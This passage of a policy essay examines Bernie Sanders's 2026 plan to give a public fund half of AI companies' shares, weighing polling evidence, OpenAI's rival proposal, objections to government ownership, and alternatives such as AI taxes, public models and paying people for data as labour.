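Rutkowski, who lives in Poland, would get nothing from the fund. *Bernie's AI Fix* (Francis, 2026) supports the plan, but a commenter on the article asks why the rest of humanity should be "left out in the cold" when it also contributed to collective human knowledge. This is a serious objection, because Sanders himself writes that the wealth must benefit humanity. A 5% payout split equally among everyone on Earth would come to about $43 each.

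A practical defence is that the US government can tax American companies and has no duty to share the revenue with Poland. Other governments could tax AI companies too, but they could not all copy this bill. If a second country took half of OpenAI on the same grounds, the company's investors and staff would keep a quarter at most. If both governments insisted on holding 50%, investors and staff would have nothing left.

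Francis gives a better reason for paying Americans in particular, which is that they have already paid for much of the research. A $4.5 million grant from the National Science Foundation supported the Stanford library project that led to Google, and the Defense Department helped develop the internet. This argument does not depend on a claim of theft. But it applies equally to smartphones, and American taxpayers already get some return when successful companies pay tax.

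None of the premises supports a stake of 50% rather than 5% or 20%. The figure seems arbitrary as an estimate of what training data contributed, and it would be the same for a chatbot company and a maker of warehouse robots. It makes more sense as a means of control, since it is the smallest stake that guarantees the fund a veto in a simple majority vote.

The investors and engineers would have to share the other half. Early investors who had put $10 billion into a company now worth $100 billion could still do very well, since half of it would be worth $50 billion. Someone who had bought shares the week before would lose half her money, unless the price had already fallen in anticipation. She might be a teacher whose pension fund had bought the shares, and Sanders's essay mentions that public pension funds hold hundreds of billions of dollars in company shares. Her $1,030 a year might or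 might not make up for the loss.

### What people were asked

The plan looks popular. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19, 2026 (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). Half the sample read about a recent proposal by "a Senator" for a law that would make AI companies hand over half their stock to "a fund owned by the American public", and were asked, "Do you support or oppose this proposal?" The other half read the same text with Bernie Sanders's name in it.

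Support was 69% among the 849 people who read about an unnamed senator's plan to take half of the AI industry's shares, and 64% among the 841 who read Sanders's name. News coverage such as *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the higher figure for the whole sample, in which about two thirds were in favour. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), naming Sanders, a democratic socialist, reduced support among Republicans from 59% to 48%.

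Respondents had to support or oppose the plan, either strongly or somewhat, with no option for being unsure. When Verasight offered "I'm not sure" in another question, about whether the government or AI companies should have the final say on safety, 35% chose it, so many people probably had no firm opinion on the share transfer either. In the version without a name, 48% supported the plan somewhat and 21% strongly.

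The question also did not tell respondents that federal appointees would vote the shares, that existing owners would lose half their stake, or that investors might put their money elsewhere. No published poll appears to have tested the plan with such drawbacks or counterarguments included. Polls on government ownership in general suggest that including them could lower support. Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) reports that 56% of voters disapproved of the federal government taking a significant stake in a private company. A CNBC poll in July 2026 also found voters wary of such stakes, according to Opinion Today (2026). Respondents may like the sound of "a fund owned by the American public" much more than government ownership, although in Sanders's bill they are the same thing.

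Wording can also increase support. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a survey of 600 people in August 2025, the same month as the Napolitan poll, found bipartisan support for the Trump administration's stake in the chipmaker Intel. The pollster linked the stake to competition with China.

Support was lower when people had to pick policies from a list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) describes a separate survey of 1,000 adults that June, in which respondents could choose any number of seven options. The most popular, chosen by about 40%, was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend. Free retraining was chosen by 37%, and only 9% wanted the government to do nothing. The two surveys are compatible, since people can accept a plan when a pollster describes it even if they wouldn't ask for it themselves. The 40% is probably a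 better guide to how many people actively want an AI dividend.

### OpenAI's own proposal

OpenAI called for a public wealth fund two months before Sanders did. Its April 2026 proposal would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in the growth from AI. Altman had also been promoting the idea privately to administration officials, according to Fortune (2026). They mainly discussed companies giving up shares voluntarily, with the returns going to public purposes such as dividends for households. Altman asked to meet Sanders in June and told him that the public should have shares in AI companies, but that 50% was too much.

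A gift of 5% would share some of the money but leave the companies' control almost untouched, because the holders of the other 95% could easily outvote the fund. Companies that gave shares voluntarily could also negotiate the terms and might expect something in return. Americans seem aware of this possibility. In Verasight's larger survey, 43% thought AI companies designed their proposals for regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% thought they designed them mainly to protect the public.

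The Trump administration has made 30 deals worth $27 billion for stakes in industries such as steel and semiconductors since January 2025, according to Schena (2026) in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. Vice President JD Vance has indicated support for stakes in AI companies too. Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, points out that the government's income from its existing stakes is not set aside for any particular use. If income from AI shares were handled the same way, workers who lost their jobs to AI would have no special claim on it.

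### The government as shareholder

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the Sanders plan as nationalization. He warned that it would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" and could end in a Chinese-style system of social control. The comparison with China is exaggerated, because the bill requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter, but his worry about government and companies merging is reasonable. Anthropic would have found it harder to refuse to let the military use its models for mass surveillance if federal appointees had held half its votes. The bill also reserves one of the commission's seven seats for someone who represents public safety or national security.

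The bill could also create a new concentration of power. Sanders complains that fewer than a dozen oligarchs control AI, but he would give seven commissioners half the votes in all their companies. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when the fund's directors at every company have the same goals. However, Sacks's objection also applies to the administration's current approach. Thirty separate deals by different agencies, with no common rules, seem more open to political favouritism than a fund whose purposes and votes are public.

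The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share the senator's aims but expect ownership to work against them. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that a government with trillions of dollars in AI shares would want the companies to grow, and would be tempted to relax regulation and suppress competition. They think Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. The bill tries to prevent such conflicts of interest by instructing the fund's directors to put public goals above profit, but that instruction would not bind Congress or the voters, whose payments would shrink whenever share prices fell.

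Copyright is a good test of their argument. The publishers suing OpenAI could win billions of dollars in damages. If the public owned half of OpenAI, it would bear half the cost, and a senator who proposed stronger rights for authors would also be proposing a smaller dividend for everyone. The public would therefore have a financial reason to let companies keep the creative work that the bill accuses them of stealing.

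### Taxes, public models and data as labour

Sanders and Schneier would share the money through taxes. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax on the energy data centres use, and others would tax the tokens that models process. Unlike the wealth fund, these taxes would bring in cash from the start, even from companies that make no profit. But their revenue would not rise automatically with share prices, companies might pass some of the cost on to customers, and the same people would still run them.

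Sanders and Schneier want governments to build their own AI models to reduce that control. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities trained on public supercomputers with appropriately licensed data. A public model would give people an alternative if they disliked a company's prices or rules, and its developers could respect artists' wishes about training. But Apertus does not seriously compete with the best commercial models, and companies have little reason to fear an alternative their customers would not choose. A government would have to spend far more to put real pressure on OpenAI or Google.

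The Sanders bill would also make companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. This is the least discussed part of the bill, but it might do more to reduce the companies' power than the shares would. If Google had to separate its AI business from its search engine, it could no longer use the profits of one to pay for the other, or promote its chatbot to everyone who searches. This would weaken two advantages, money and access to customers, that the AI Now Institute blames for concentration. It would not weaken the advantage in computing, because the bill counts chips, data centres and models as AI businesses and would let one company keep them all. Congress could also pass such a rule without taking any shares.

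An older proposal would pay people for their data as a form of labour. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that companies should pay people whenever their data helped to earn money. He gave the example of translators, whose work is used to train translation programs. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and three colleagues contrasted this view with that of technology companies, which treat data as capital, a by-product of people's activity that the companies collect and own. If data is labour, the people who produce it should be able to earn from it and form unions to bargain over the price.

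Payment per item fits the collective-knowledge argument better than a national fund does, because the money would go to the people who contributed. It would pay Rutkowski, who is in Poland, but not an American who had contributed nothing. However, with hundreds of millions of pictures to pay for, each person would receive little.

A union that could withhold data would also have some control, at least over data that companies still need. It could do little about the paintings and novels that companies have already copied. Its members would have more leverage if they produced something new that a model could not easily learn elsewhere, as Meta's engineers do when the company records them at their computers. Freelancers in the United States who withheld their data together could face antitrust challenges.
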